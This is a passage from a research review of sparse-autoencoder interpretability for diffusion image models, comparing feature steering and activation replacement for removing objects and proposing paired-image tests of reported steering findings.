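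They compared the two on four SAE methods. Three ran on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark, and the fourth on SDXL Turbo. A classifier measured how often the object had gone, and a vision-language model judged whether the picture contained visual artefacts:

| SAE method | Object gone, steering | Object gone, replacement | Artefacts, steering | Artefacts, replacement |
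|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.1% | 94.0% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9% | 14.4% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Steering has a higher removal rate than replacement with two of the four SAEs, but the methods differ mainly in the damage they cause, which the removal rate doesn't measure. The benefit of replacement also varies by object. With SAeUron, replacement reduced artefacts from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs.

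Human annotators found a larger difference between steering and replacement than the automatic scorer, a vision-language model, did. On a set of 150 images, 18 annotators found artefacts in 90.7% of the images steered with SAEmnesia and 10.0% of those made with replacement. The model found them in 39.5% and 14.0%. It missed most of the damage from steering and slightly overstated the damage from replacement, so it measured a gap of about 26 points where the annotators found about 81.

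Cassano and colleagues attribute the artefacts to activations outside the range the generator normally produces. At SAeUron's median strength, 27.6% of the steered values fell outside the original distribution. Replacement uses only activations the model has just computed, although it puts them in unusual places.

The claim that the features detect objects well rests mainly on a set of displayed masks, which fit the objects closely by the end of denoising. But using SAeUron to replace only the detected patches removed the object in just 49.1% of images. Reaching the 85.4% in the table required widening the mask by one patch on every side. A mask that looks right can therefore miss part of what the model uses to draw the object.

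On SDXL Turbo, neither method removed the object in more than about 14% of images, possibly in part because both intervened on the block up.0.1. Surkov and colleagues associate that block mainly with colour and texture, and in their benchmark the features for adding objects came mostly from another block. Repeating the test in each block would show whether the low removal rate was due to the features or the choice of block.

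*DifFRACT* reports another failure of this kind. For the prompt "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness was active on the word "without", as it should be. Amplifying it and related features left the cat out of 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% with no intervention. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images.

Two features can also detect the same thing but have different effects. Mazur and colleagues found two features, in adjacent layers, that were active on reflections in much the same places. Suppressing the earlier feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 images, and the water or mirror surface stayed intact in 38 of them. For the later feature, the surface stayed intact in 18 of 48. One annotator labelled these images. A vision-language model labelled far fewer reflections as removed, but the earlier layer also did better by its labels.

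A high detection score is a good reason to try a feature in an intervention, but researchers still need to measure what the intervention does to the images. Papers should report the detection score and the intervention's effect separately, because intervening on a feature that detects a concept well may not change that concept in the images.

### Testing observations made from examples

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX Schnell and measured how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. They also used a vision-language model to score how well text descriptions matched the features. Their findings about steering are plausible but come mainly from examples. All of these findings could be tested with paired images.

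Researchers found that a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". They suggest that a feature works only if the image is already close to what the feature represents. To test this, a researcher could write 50 prompts for drawings and 50 for photographs, steer both sets over the same range of strengths, and ask blind judges which image in each pair looks more like anime. If the photographs start to look like anime at higher strengths, they only need stronger steering. If they break up before they look like anime, that supports the explanation.

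Shabalin and colleagues also report that steering at every step introduced noticeable artefacts, so their examples steer only the first five of seven steps. Steering the late steps could be harmful, or steering at all seven could be too much. Comparing steering at the first five steps with steering at the last five, at equal strength, would help separate these explanations. The features might also fit the late steps badly, since most of the SAEs were trained on one-step generations, where the input is pure noise. Training another SAE on late-step activations and repeating the comparison would test that.

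Subtracting a feature removed only small details, and it needed much more complex prompts than adding one. A detector could measure how often subtraction removes an object, and a segmentation model could measure how large the removed objects were. The prompts would have to produce the object reliably without the intervention. Running the test in several blocks would also show whether large objects are hard to remove throughout the model or only in the layer the researchers mainly studied, about halfway through.
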